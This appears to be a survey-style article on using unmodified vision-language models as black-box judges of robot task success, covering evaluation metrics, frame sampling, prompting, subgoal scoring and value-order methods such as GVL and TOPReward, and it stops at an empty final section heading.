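# General-purpose foundation models as black-box evaluators of robots and other embodied agents

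## Robot policies, rollouts and model judges

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. The best-known ones, such as Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT and Alibaba's Qwen, are foundation models, which their makers train on very broad data and offer for general use rather than for a particular robot. Robotics researchers now give these models a recording of a robot's attempt at a task and ask whether the robot succeeded. They may report the answer as a score in a published comparison, use it to choose which recordings go into a training set, or use it as the reward from which a robot learns. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) observe in *FailBench* that researchers typically treat the model's answer as ground truth, meaning the correct answer against which one checks everything else.

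The practice is a way of evaluating embodied agents, which are systems that act in a physical or simulated world through a body, usually a robot arm.

### From an instruction to a verdict

Suppose someone gives a robot arm in a kitchen the instruction "put the cup in the sink". The arm runs a policy, a program that turns observations into actions and is usually a neural network. The policy takes the instruction and the current camera image and returns the next movements. The arm moves, the camera takes another image, and the loop repeats until time runs out. Each recorded attempt is called a rollout.

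Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEval*, a system of robot stations that test policies around the clock, write the problem down formally. The policy is π(a | o, l), a rule for choosing an action a given an observation o and an instruction l. The task is a function T that assigns 1 to every state of the world in which the job is done and 0 to every other state. What the experimenter wants is the probability that the policy reaches a state with T = 1 when the starting position of the cup and the arm varies from trial to trial. Nobody can compute that probability directly, so experimenters run N rollouts, look at the final states s₁ to s_N, and take the share of successes:

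estimated success rate = (T(s₁) + … + T(s_N)) / N

The arithmetic is simple, but T is hard to evaluate because a person or an automated system has to look at each final state and assign it a 1 or a 0.

In a simulator this is easy, because the program that draws the kitchen also stores the exact position of every object in it, and a short rule can read those positions. BEHAVIOR, which simulates household tasks, has such a rule for *inside*. To check whether the cup is inside the sink, the code finds the centre of the cup's bounding box. It tests whether that point lies within the sink's bounding box, and then within the volume marked as the part of the sink that can hold things. If both tests pass, the cup is inside. The rule uses no images, and the same state always gives the same result.

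Such a rule can still be wrong, because the condition a programmer wrote may differ from what the instruction requires. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited the rules for 142 tasks in three simulated benchmarks and found 61 defects in 49 tasks. One rule accepts a straw lying across the rim of a cup as a straw inside the cup. Another accepts a computer mouse as placed on its stand while the gripper still holds it 21 cm in the air, because the rule checks the "open" command sent to the gripper and ignores the fingers. Forty of the defects credit robots with work they have not done, and the other 21 do the reverse. When the team repaired the rules and rescored the same rollouts, up to 9.1% of a policy's verdicts changed, though the ranking of the policies stayed the same on all three benchmarks. Mismatches with the instruction can have a larger effect.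 *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) recounts an analysis in which 98 of one agent's 413 failures traced back to success criteria that the instruction either left out or contradicted. These rules are a good but imperfect reference, and much of the research on model judges takes them as the truth.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 ways to check robot behaviour, explains that these rules stay in simulation because they need the object's pose (its position and orientation), which a physics engine reports exactly and a camera system only estimates. One of the AutoEval stations has a task similar to the cup task, "put the eggplant in the blue sink", with a plastic eggplant. The human evaluators there count a success if the eggplant is fully inside the sink at the end of the attempt. The station's camera provides a 256 by 256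 pixel image taken from above. From that image, a judge has to work out whether the eggplant is all the way in or propped on the edge, possibly with the gripper blocking the view. Navasardyan and colleagues note that the deciding detail, such as whether a gripper's jaws have closed, may take up only a few dozen pixels of a shot framed to show the whole workspace.

### Who or what can judge

In this literature, a judge is anything that takes a rollout and an instruction and returns a verdict or a score. People were the first judges, and the others are still usually checked against them. People are expensive and also make mistakes. Wan and colleagues find that researchers report how well a judge agrees with the human reference far more often than they report the human error rate. In simulation, the standard judge is a hand-written rule.

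For real robots, one option is a classifier trained for a single task. Zhou and colleagues collected about 1,000 images of success and failure for each task, which took less than ten minutes of steering the arm by hand. They then fine-tuned PaliGemma, a small open VLM, on those images until it could reliably answer questions such as "Is the drawer open? Answer yes or no" for that drawer. Each new task needs new images and more training. The method works well on the tasks it was trained for, but in 50 trials of the eggplant task, the classifier counted three failures as successes because the arm had not cleared the scene properly beforehand. It judges from an image of the final state, so it cannot distinguish an eggplant that the robot has just delivered from one that was already there.

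A specialist judge is a VLM fine-tuned on robot data from many tasks, either to detect success and failure or to give a progress score, which estimates how much of the task is complete. For example, *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) fine-tuned a model on 52,598 episode records. The model takes the instruction, ten frames of the attempt and the final frames from any other cameras, and predicts whether the robot completed the task.

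The remaining candidate is a general VLM that nobody has adapted to robots at all. The researcher sends Gemini or GPT the instruction, the video or some frames from it, and the question. (Researchers also build failure monitors that read a policy's internal signals while it runs. Those are tied to one policy and its architecture, whereas a judge that needs only the recording can in principle score any robot.)

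In this last arrangement, "without retraining" and "black-box" describe different properties. "Without retraining" means the researcher leaves the model's weights, the numbers that are set by training and determine how the network behaves, exactly as the maker released them. PaliGemma in AutoEval is also a VLM, but it doesn't meet this condition because fine-tuning changed its weights. "Black-box" means the researcher uses only the model's inputs and outputs and never looks at its weights or internal states. Researchers have no other option with Gemini and GPT, because their makers keep the weights and sell access through an API, a service that other programs call over the internet. Anyone can download Qwen3-VL and inspect it, so using it as a black box is a choice.

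A third term, "zero-shot", is stricter than "without retraining" because it also rules out worked examples in the prompt. *Learning Manipulation Skills through Robot Chain-of-Thought with Sparse Failure Guidance* (2024) used GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model of the time, without retraining but not zero-shot. The researchers first gave the model an example picture of a box with its door open and explained that an open door means 1 and anything else means 0. Then they sent the final image of a rollout and asked for the output.

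### How to measure a judge

To check a judge, we need a set of rollouts with known outcomes. Recall is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and specificity is the share of real failures that it labels as failures. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, while plain accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. The invented counts below are for 100 attempts to put the cup in the sink, of which 20 succeeded and 80 failed.

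| Judge | Successes called success (of 20) | Failures called failure (of 80) | Recall | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | Plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 18 | 56 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Strict judge | 14 | 72 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Always answers "failure" | 0 | 80 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The bottom row is a judge that ignores the recording altogether, and by plain accuracy it beats the lenient judge, which gets most rollouts of both kinds right. The reason is visible once plain accuracy is written out. If p is the share of rollouts that really succeed, then

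plain accuracy = p × recall + (1 − p) × specificity

When p is 0.2, accuracy gives specificity four times the weight of recall, so a judge that always answers no scores 0.80. Balanced accuracy weights the two equally whatever p is, so a judge that always gives the same answer scores 0.50, the same as chance.

Low values of p are common in practice. Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa365*, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated kitchens, tested four leading kinds of policy on 50 tasks and found average success rates between 6.1% and 20.0%. A judge that always answered "failure" would have a plain accuracy of 80% to 94% on those rollouts. *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) reports that a later system succeeded in 354 of 1,500 episodes (23.6%) when the benchmark's maintainer re-evaluated it. Success varied widely by task. The robot moved an object from the sink to the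 counter in 29 of 30 attempts but never fetched the toasted bread. Recall is undefined for the toast task because there are no successes to divide by, so balanced accuracy is undefined too.

Navasardyan and colleagues encountered both problems with real judges. One of their 14 sources contains only failures, so they had to leave it out of their average. RoboFAC-7B, a specialist judge, correctly labeled all 30 videos in that source as failures. But its balanced accuracy averaged only 0.51 on the other 13 sources, because it answers "failure" almost regardless of what the video shows.

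Balanced accuracy is 0.80 for both the lenient and the strict judge in the table, but for most purposes the two are not interchangeable. If the verdicts are used to select training data, a false success adds a failed attempt to the training set, while a false failure only discards a usable one. If the verdicts are used to calculate a published success rate, the lenient judge's verdicts would give 42% and the strict judge's 22%, when the true rate is 20%. Wan and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report the two error rates separately, with the number of labels behind each, and readers should be wary of any judge for which only the average is available.

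### From SuccessVQA to unmodified commercial models

The idea of asking a VLM whether the robot succeeded can be traced fairly clearly to *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023). The paper treated success detection as visual question answering, the established task of answering a text question about an image or video, and called the result SuccessVQA. The researchers took recordings in which people had marked the moment of success, cut them into eight-frame clips, and attached a question to each, such as "Did the robot successfully insert a medium gear?" The right answer was yes if the clip ended in a state of success. They used the same format for agents in a simulated playroom, a real arm handling gears, and first-person videos of people doing everyday tasks. For the gears, they counted an attempt as successful only if the model answered no for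 the first clip and yes for the last. This rule should also prevent a false success when an eggplant is left over from the previous trial.

The researchers fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter version of Flamingo, a VLM from DeepMind, for each of the three settings. They compared it with detectors that other engineers had built specially for the playroom and for the gears. On gear insertion in familiar conditions, the special-purpose detectors were better, with balanced accuracies of 98% to 99% against Flamingo's 94% to 96%. When the researchers switched to a camera at the back of the basket, a view that neither system had seen in training, the special-purpose detectors fell to between 51% and 78%, while Flamingo stayed at about 90%. In the playroom, on tasks absent from the training data, Flamingo reached 59% and the special-purpose detector performed at chance. Human raters score around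 88% there, since they do not always agree with one another. Broad training seems to have improved Flamingo's robustness to change more than its accuracy in familiar conditions, which makes it useful to someone with a new robot or a new kitchen.

These results all depended on fine-tuning. In the playroom, the unmodified Flamingo performed close to chance. On the videos of everyday tasks, it scored 50%, rising to 52% with four examples in the prompt and 62% after fine-tuning. Du and colleagues concluded that zero-shot and few-shot performance was not yet sufficient. The work that founded this line of research is therefore also evidence against black-box use, at least with the models of 2023.

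Luo (2024), in *Vision-Language Models for Robot Success Detection*, also fine-tuned a model, but a different one, the open MiniGPT-4, using recordings from two robot datasets collected at Berkeley. A handful of recordings from the test setting were enough to train an accurate detector, but what the model learned in one environment transferred poorly to another. Luo suggested that stronger models such as Gemini and GPT-4 might do better.

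Other researchers were already testing commercial models as they were released. *Task Success is not Enough* (2024) gave the January 2024 version of GPT-4V videos of robot behaviour and asked it to criticise anything undesirable. It caught 69% of the undesirable events, and 62% of its criticisms were correct, but it also criticised every video of good behaviour. With perfect information about what was visible in the scene, 98% of its criticisms were correct, which suggests that GPT-4V was weak at reading the images, not at reasoning about them. Results were more favourable in the box-door experiment from the same year, where GPT-4V's verdicts determined which attempts a robot would learn from. On most tasks the robot learned about as well as it did with the simulator's verdicts, though on some it did worse.

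In 2026, Wan and colleagues described pretrained multimodal models as the default judge on real hardware. FailBench, from the same year, uses SuccessVQA's yes-or-no question to test 11 judges on 2,197 recorded attempts. Six are general models with no robotics training, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o, and five are specialist judges.

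## The case for a general model as the measuring instrument

The first argument for using an unmodified VLM is that real trials take a lot of time and labour. Someone has to reset the scene, start the robot, watch it and write down the result, and each robot can make only one attempt at a time. Researchers therefore typically compare policies on only 20 to 30 real trials, which is too few for statistically significant conclusions (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025, *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*). According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy, with a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there and a 20% risk of missing a real one. Some teams do work at that scale. Zhou and colleagues cite the evaluation of OpenVLA, a policy meant for many tasks,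 which took more than 2,500 rollouts and over 100 hours of human labour.

An automatic judge removes only part of this labour, because it can't put the cup back on the counter. If a person is already there to do that, noting whether the cup ended up in the sink takes only a few more seconds. The judge saves much more labour when the recordings already exist, when the robot resets its own scene, or when the researcher wants to know more than whether the attempt passed.

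### Human comparisons and trained classifiers

The largest alternative that uses human evaluators is *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), which ran at seven universities. An evaluator requests two policies from a central server, which hides their identities. The evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction and runs both policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions. The evaluator then gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, picks the better one and explains the choice in writing. Evaluators made 612 comparisons among seven policies.

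To check the resulting ranking, the researchers also had the evaluators score the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 rollouts. The paired comparisons reproduced this exhaustive ranking better than a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks and 44 rollouts per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The evaluators also noticed differences that the progress scores missed, and regularly preferred one of two policies they had scored equally, for instance because it moved more confidently.

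Every RoboArena verdict needs a person at a robot. RoboArena also uses only one type of robot arm, and because evaluators choose their own scenes, it is hard to vary one factor at a time, as *RoboColosseum* (2026) notes. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, adds that RoboArena's results are reported without confidence intervals.

AutoEval, the system of robot stations described earlier, replaces the human evaluator with a classifier for each scene. Zhou and colleagues use a classifier only once its accuracy exceeds 95%. Otherwise, they collect the images it misclassified and retrain it. Setting up a new task takes up to three hours of human work and about five hours in total, including training a second policy to reset the scene. After that, a station can run about 850 rollouts in 24 hours with three human interventions, which reduces human time by more than 99%.

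Across six policies and five tasks, AutoEval's success rates had an average correlation of 0.942 with those from human-run evaluations. Individual results could still differ widely. For one policy on a cloth-folding task, AutoEval recorded 12 successes in 50 attempts, and the human-run evaluation recorded 3 in 50. These were separate sets of attempts, so the classifier may not account for the whole gap. Navasardyan and colleagues also point out that the correlation tests the entire system and leaves the classifier's own accuracy unknown.

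AutoEval is an impressive result for five tasks, but preparing 500 tasks the same way would be a heavy burden for a laboratory. Zhou and colleagues expected that better models might eventually need only a few examples.

### What the general model is supposed to add

ElMallah, Chhajer and Lee (2025), in *Score the Steps, Not Just the Goal*, go further and propose using no task-specific training. Their framework, StepEval, is the most explicit statement of the black-box position. Their argument depends on several premises, some better supported than others.

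People who use general models as evaluators assume that pretraining has already given the model the knowledge it needs. A model trained on huge numbers of captioned images should recognize a cup in a sink, even if none of those images showed the robot being evaluated. *D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provides some support. Its experiments used 54 new recorded attempts at 14 tasks, such as "dose exactly 16 g of coffee beans", and measured how well each judge's scores reproduced the true order of the attempts, on a scale from -1 to 1. Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.44 with a plain request and 0.67 with a more structured prompt, while the best judge trained on robot data reached 0.56.

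But a model that has the knowledge may not use it. In the same paper, the researchers showed GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt, told it that the robot was "unfolding the shirt", and asked for a score at each time step. The model wrote a short program that measured how much the picture changed between frames, so its scores rewarded movement regardless of what the robot was doing to the shirt.

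The case for a general model also assumes that a recording is enough to evaluate a robot. If so, researchers need no extra sensors or evaluation code, and they can score old experiments as easily as new ones. ElMallah and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on the camera, because it can be hard to tell from a single angle whether water flowed into a bowl. Navasardyan and colleagues found that judges do little better than chance when success depends on physical contact. Chen had a person label 200 videos from public robot datasets, and the outcome was unclear in 65. More knowledge of everyday objects would not help much with videos like these, so the camera has to count as part of the measuring instrument.

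The case also assumes that one judge can serve many robots and tasks. In practice one model can be used to judge them all, but it is not equally accurate on all of them. Chen tested four current general models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 268 rollouts from one model of robot arm, where their balanced accuracies were 92% to 93%. On 459 rollouts from a mix of other laboratories and robots, the same four models reached only 74% to 79%. Chen's fine-tuned judge did no better on this mixed set than the model it started from, so training a specialist does not easily solve the problem.

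Finally, the judge should improve whenever the underlying model does. A laboratory that has trained its own classifier must retrain it to benefit from a better model, but a laboratory that uses a prompt can give the same prompt to the new model. Memmel and colleagues tried their prompting method on 28 models from four families and found that scores rose with the models' capability.

But this depends on how one queries the model. TOPReward, which reads the probability a model gives to the answer "True", got worse with more capable models. GVL, which shows the model the frames in shuffled order, improved much more slowly. In *MotorMind* (2026), one unmodified VLM both directs a robot and checks the outcome. The system performed better with a stronger model, but most of its remaining errors were misreadings of the scene and premature claims that the task was complete.

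### Scoring each step

StepEval also argues for measuring which parts of a task a robot completes. ElMallah and colleagues divide a task into n ordered subgoals and give each rollout a list of outcomes, y = (y₁, …, yₙ), where each entry is 1 if the robot achieved that subgoal and 0 if it did not. For transferring water, the subgoals might be to pick up the cup, align it over the bowl, pour, and put the cup down. A robot that does everything except pour gets (1, 1, 0, 1), and one that never touches the cup gets (0, 0, 0, 0). The usual success score is 1 only when every entry is 1, so it counts both rollouts as failures.

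They illustrate the loss with a pancake-flipping policy from an earlier guide to robot evaluation. The policy picked up the spatulas and flipped the pancake every time, but it completed the whole task in only 17% of attempts because it usually failed to get the pancake onto the plate. Someone who knew only the 17% figure might spend months improving the robot's grasp.

Partial credit can also save trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a statistical test that needs 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish a certain difference between policies, but only 18 trials with continuous scores. The obstacle is the labour of scoring. In *FineVLA* (2026), for example, people checked the subgoals by hand for ten trials of every task. StepEval would have a model such as GPT-4o do this checking. The researcher writes the list of subgoals, records the rollouts and sends both to the model. Software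 then averages the answers for each subgoal.

Later steps in a task usually depend on earlier ones, so their success rates are not independent evidence. *RealDexUMI* (2026) counts a subgoal only if the robot has completed all the preceding ones, and uses the unaveraged counts to diagnose failures.

The judge's mistakes also accumulate across subgoals. If a judge is right about each subgoal 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get all four steps of the water task right in only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of rollouts. ElMallah and colleagues expect some mistakes to be linked, because a judge that misses a failed grasp may go on to misjudge the steps that follow. *VaDar* (2026), which has Gemini 3.6 Flash mark every subgoal true or false, guards against this by instructing the model in its prompt not to infer that a step is complete just from the expected order of the task.

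StepEval provides little evidence that black-box judging works. ElMallah and colleagues call it a "blueprint" and report no validation study. Their sample report, in which a model scores 100 rollouts for $5 with 90% accuracy, only illustrates the format. They mention preliminary experiments with automatic prompt improvement but give no figures. Their design treats comparing the judge with known outcomes as an optional diagnostic for users who have labels. I think it should be required, because without it nobody can tell whether a low score for pouring reflects the robot or the judge.

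### Availability and credibility

Wan and colleagues' survey centres on that problem. They compare judges by availability and credibility. Availability covers how few resources a verdict takes, how early in a rollout it arrives and how often one can ask for it. Credibility is how much we can learn about the task from a high score. They group the judges by where the judgment comes from and conclude that credibility falls as availability rises.

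| Source of the judgment | Availability | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Costly and sparse | Closest to what the task intends, though people can be inconsistent |
| A written rule | Cheap once the exact state of the scene is available | Strong where the rule captures the task |
| A trained or pretrained model | Cheap, and possible for every frame of many tasks | Depends on how well the model handles new data |
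| The policy's own internal signals | Almost free, since the policy computes them anyway | Indirect, because they describe the policy and not the task |

They expect a trade-off because judges that require less human effort rely on substitutes for a person's understanding of the task. A person can look at the eggplant and decide whether it is where the instruction meant it to be. A trained classifier applies a pattern from earlier human labels, and it becomes less reliable as new rollouts differ more from those it was trained on. Using a policy's confidence in its own actions takes even less effort, but that confidence will stay high if the policy doesn't detect a failure. Scores from these substitutes are also easier to exploit, which matters when a robot learns from them.

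This broad pattern has exceptions. In a simulator, a written rule takes almost no resources to apply and is usually more credible than any image-based model. Wan and colleagues limit their conclusion to the physical world.

AutoEval's drawer classifier was tested on images of that drawer before anyone relied on it. But as Wan and colleagues observe, a general VLM that judges from pretraining alone has to work on new robots and tasks before anyone has compared its verdicts with real outcomes. A researcher can supply the missing evidence by labelling a sample of rollouts. The practical case for a general model is then that people can check a few hundred verdicts instead of producing many thousands themselves, which is a narrower claim but, I think, a more convincing one.

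### What the instrument has to pass

The most basic test of a judge is whether its verdicts match true outcomes. With few labels, the result is imprecise. If a judge accepts 5 of 50 known failures, its measured error is 10%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 21%. Wan and colleagues also want to know how often two human labellers agree, since disagreement between them limits what the test can show about any judge.

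The verdict should also stay the same when only the presentation changes, for example when someone rewords the instruction or selects slightly different frames. None of the nine metrics that Wan and colleagues recommend covers this directly. Chen calls sensitivity to wording a known weakness of such judges but did not test for it.

Stability alone is easy to achieve, since a judge that always answers "success" is perfectly stable. The verdict must also change when the outcome does, even if the two recordings look almost alike. Memmel and colleagues illustrate this with the task "hit the enter key". In the failed attempt, the gripper comes close to the right key without pressing it, and only a small change on the computer screen marks the successful attempt. GVL, TOPReward and a plainly prompted VLM all gave both attempts high scores.

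The last requirement is a known error rate on the kind of data the judge will evaluate. Chen's results show that an error rate measured on other data can be badly misleading. GPT-6 Astra has a balanced accuracy of 93.3% on the single type of arm, so a laboratory relying on that figure would expect about 7 wrong verdicts in every 100, given equal numbers of successes and failures. If its rollouts were like those from the other laboratories, it would get about 22. The remedy is for the laboratory to label some of its own rollouts, and to do so again when the robot, the camera or the judge changes.

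## How a score is obtained from an unmodified model

Memmel and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash ranked the same recordings much more accurately with a structured prompt than with a plain one. An error rate therefore measures the whole procedure, including the choice of frames, the wording of the question and the rule that turns the answer into a number.

### Frames and cameras

A half-minute attempt filmed at 30 frames per second produces 900 frames, and researchers usually send the judge only a few. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) uses five. Memmel and colleagues send eight by default, and Chen's RoboJev takes ten. The scoring procedure included with *OSCAR* (2026), a world model that generates video of what a robot's actions would lead to, uses 32. All four methods use evenly spaced frames.

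Evenly spaced frames can miss short events. If K frames cover an attempt of S seconds from beginning to end, the gap between them is S / (K − 1). For a 30-second attempt, five frames are 7.5 seconds apart and 32 frames are just under one second apart. If the robot touches a key for half a second at a random moment, the chance that a frame includes the contact is about 7% with five frames and 52% with 32. This matters most when the end of the recording doesn't show the outcome. In the task "hit the enter key", the final frame doesn't show the change on the computer screen. For their own benchmark, Memmel and colleagues therefore took every sixtieth frame, with a minimum of eight.

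More frames do not always help. Gumbsch and colleagues tested the open model Qwen3-VL-8B on two simulated tasks and got better results with five frames than with the full video or the final frame alone. Results also got worse when they asked the model to explain its answer or added a recording of a successful attempt to the prompt. They suspect that longer inputs make the question harder for the model. But they measured results by how well a robot learned from the model's verdicts, which is only indirect evidence of how accurate the verdicts were.

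The camera that suits the policy may not suit the judge. For the task of putting a can in a container, Gumbsch and colleagues' policy used a camera on the gripper, while the judge received a view of the whole scene. RoboJev's final images from the extra cameras show the end state from several sides at the price of one image each. ElMallah and colleagues give a formula for that price:

cost per rollout = α × T / 1000 + β × M

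Here α is the provider's charge per 1,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word), T is the number of tokens, β is the charge per image and M is the number of images. Sending every frame from a second camera doubles the last term. Higher resolution also costs more, so some researchers crop the image to the region needed to judge the outcome.

### Asking for a yes or no

OSCAR scores rollouts with a typical plain query. It sends 32 frames of the generated video to GPT-5 in chronological order, along with the robot's instruction. GPT-5 must judge whether the rollout completes the task and return its answer as a single JSON object, which other software can read. The prompt leaves out the caption that guided the video's generation, so GPT-5 has only the evidence a human rater would have.

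Gumbsch and colleagues use a shorter version, in which the model must output only 1 or 0. Removing the explanation and cutting the video to five frames made their judge about ten times faster.

A plain query often leaves the model to decide what counts as success. RoboJev's prompt instead specifies that the robot must have completed the instruction by the end of the attempt, and that a dropped object, a wrong placement or an unfinished attempt counts as failure. Without such a definition, errors can go in either direction. When Gumbsch and colleagues showed Qwen3-VL-8B partial clips of a robot putting a can in a container, it recognised every completed state but also labelled 26% of the unfinished ones as successes, often as soon as the gripper picked up the can. With the same query format, the model answered 0 to every clip of a robot pulling a box with a stick, even when the robot had finished.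 Researchers therefore can't correct the verdicts by assuming that the model is always too lenient.

### Asking about each subgoal

StepEval, which ElMallah and colleagues proposed for scoring each step, needs only one query per rollout. The prompt contains the list of subgoals, all the selected frames, and a question about which subgoals the robot achieved. Software then converts the written reply into one bit per subgoal.

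If one query covers all the subgoals, the model has to identify which frames are relevant to each. The alternative is to send a separate query for each subgoal, with only the frames from that part of the attempt. The four-step water task then takes four queries, and a person or program must first find the right frames.

ElMallah and colleagues define two accuracy measures for users who have labels: the share of rollouts in which the judge is right about a particular subgoal, and the share in which it is right about every subgoal. Suppose a judge scores ten water rollouts and makes one mistake on each of the four subgoals. It is 90% accurate on each subgoal, but it gets the whole list right in only 60% of rollouts if the four mistakes fall in different rollouts, and in 90% if they all fall in one. Researchers need the first measure to find out where a policy fails and the second to diagnose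 individual attempts.

The judge can score only the subgoals on the list. If the robot pours the water and then knocks the bowl over, it still gets a full score unless the list includes a subgoal about the bowl.

### Shuffled frames

Generative Value Learning (GVL) obtains a completion percentage for each video frame from a vision-language model (VLM). Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Vision Language Models Are In-Context Value Learners* after finding that a model given the frames in order tended to return steadily rising percentages for every video, whether or not the robot was making progress. They hypothesize that VLMs learn from videos whose frames are in order, so the order itself becomes a cue.

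GVL removes the cue by shuffling the frames. The first frame stays in place as a reference point because many videos also make sense backwards. For example, a reversed video of a drawer opening looks like a drawer closing. The model then writes a percentage for each of the other frames, one after another, with all the images and its earlier answers in its input. Finally, software puts the percentages back in chronological order.

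To measure the quality of these percentages, Ma and colleagues introduced value-order correlation (VOC). It is a rank correlation between the model's percentages and the true order of the frames. A VOC of 1 means that the two orders match exactly, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that the model has reversed the video. For n frames with no tied scores, the formula is

VOC = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

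where d is the difference between a frame's position in time and its position when the frames are sorted by score. With five frames, this simplifies to 1 − Σd² / 20. The invented examples below are for putting a cup in a sink.

| What happened | Scores for frames 1 to 5 | Ranks of the scores | Σd² | VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot puts the cup in the sink | 0, 20, 60, 45, 100 | 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 | 2 | 0.9 |
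| The robot carries the cup to the sink but leaves it on the rim | 0, 20, 40, 60, 70 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| The robot lifts the cup and puts it back | 0, 30, 60, 20, 10 | 1, 4, 5, 3, 2 | 18 | 0.1 |

The attempt that ends on the rim has a higher VOC than the successful one. VOC uses only the order of the scores, so it makes no difference whether the last score is 70 or 100.

Value-order correlation (VOC) is a reasonable measure on expert demonstrations, because later frames are closer to the goal. But a model can get a perfect VOC on every demonstration just by giving later frames higher scores, and it would then give the same rising scores to a failure. On Memmel and colleagues' benchmark, a plain prompt had a higher VOC than their own method (0.96 against 0.91) but was much worse at ranking successful attempts above failed ones (0.44 against 0.67).

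Shuffling makes VOC somewhat more useful for detecting failures, because a model has trouble ordering the frames of an attempt that makes no progress. Ma and colleagues classified an attempt as a failure if its VOC was below 0.5. On six simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, this method was right 71% of the time, compared with 62% for a direct yes-or-no question. Without shuffling, successes and failures had nearly the same distribution of VOC.

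GVL also depends on giving the model all the frames together. On one dataset of robot demonstrations, its average VOC was 0.74, but it fell to −0.08 when the researchers asked about each frame separately. Worked examples in the prompt can also help. On 250 harder tasks for a two-armed robot, one example raised the median VOC from 0.12 to 0.37. In a smaller set of tasks, even a video of a person doing the same job helped.

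### OpenGVL's results

Budzianowski, Wiśnios and colleagues (2025), in *OpenGVL*, used GVL to compare 13 models. They took 50 recordings from each of four public datasets and showed each model 15 randomly chosen frames per recording, in shuffled order. These are some of the average VOC scores without examples in the prompt:

| Model | NYU Door | Berkeley MVP | CMU Stretch | NYU Franka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
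| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking (open) | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B (open) | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-3-4B (open) | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.04 |

Open models reached about 60% to 70% of the best commercial scores. Adding two worked examples to the prompt improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's result on all four datasets but lowered GPT-4o's score on NYU Franka from 0.53 to 0.29. All these models predate the current generation, so the differences between datasets are probably more informative now than the model rankings.

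The benchmark also has two hidden datasets, which its makers keep private so that no model can train on them. Both show electronics being assembled to within a fraction of a millimetre, one by a person and the other by two robot arms. Without examples, the models did no better than chance on these datasets. Even an excellent score on them would not show that a model can recognise a failed assembly, because OpenGVL's *Task Completion Leaderboard* gives their completion rate as 100%. Budzianowski and colleagues describe a high VOC as "necessary but not sufficient".

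A low VOC is also hard to interpret. One public dataset scored low with the instruction "Dig grass and dump in dump truck", which doesn't specify how much grass to dig. Ma and colleagues got an average of −0.01 on DROID, a large set of household recordings, and in many of the low-scoring videos the camera angle was poor or the arm or the objects were largely hidden. The problem may be the instruction, the camera, the robot or the judge, and someone has to look at the recording to find out which.

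### The probability of "True"

GVL requires a model to write a well-formatted list of numbers, and smaller open models are bad at that. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) argue in *TOPReward* that such models may understand the video better than their written numbers suggest. Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every possible next token. TOPReward uses one of these probabilities instead of the generated text.

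The prompt contains a video, a statement that the robot in it completes the instruction, and a question about whether the statement is true. The score is log p, where p is the probability that the next token is "True". To get a progress curve, software reruns the model on longer and longer portions of the video, from the first frame alone to the whole recording. p should rise as evidence of completion builds up.

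For display and for VOC, the software then rescales each curve so that its lowest point is 0 and its highest is 1. This removes the information needed to detect a failure. If p rises from 0.001 to 0.9 in a successful attempt and from 0.001 to 0.01 in a failed one, both rescaled curves end at 1, so telling the attempts apart requires the raw scores.

With Qwen3-VL-8B, TOPReward averaged a VOC of 0.87 over 33 public datasets, compared with 0.22 for GVL on the same model. VOC does not measure whether a score depends on the instruction, so Chen and colleagues also paired 150 successful videos with the wrong instructions. The average log p fell from −1.68 to −5.04, which corresponds to a drop in typical probability from about 19% to about 0.6%. In their next test, on 150 successful and 129 failed attempts, a combination of several TOPReward-style scores ranked a random success above a random failure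 about 94% of the time, slightly more often than Robometer, a specialist judge.

TOPReward did less well on Memmel and colleagues' benchmark, where it was the worst of the methods compared at ranking attempts. The tasks were different, and the 94% came from a more elaborate score than the basic log p. The prompt's wording may also have contributed to the poor result, since it presents success as a fact before asking the model to check it.

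TOPReward needs token probabilities, which many commercial APIs do not return. Memmel and colleagues report that Gemini 3 does not provide them. Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but TOPReward's VOC on that model was 0.43, below GVL's 0.57. A likely reason is that the Gemini API wraps every prompt in a chat template, which adds markers showing whose turn it is. When Chen and colleagues added such a template to Qwen3-VL-8B, the average VOC fell from 0.95 to 0.50. TOPReward requires no retraining, but it is black-box only in a loose sense, because it works best when the researcher runs the model and controls its exact input text.

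### Describe, then assess

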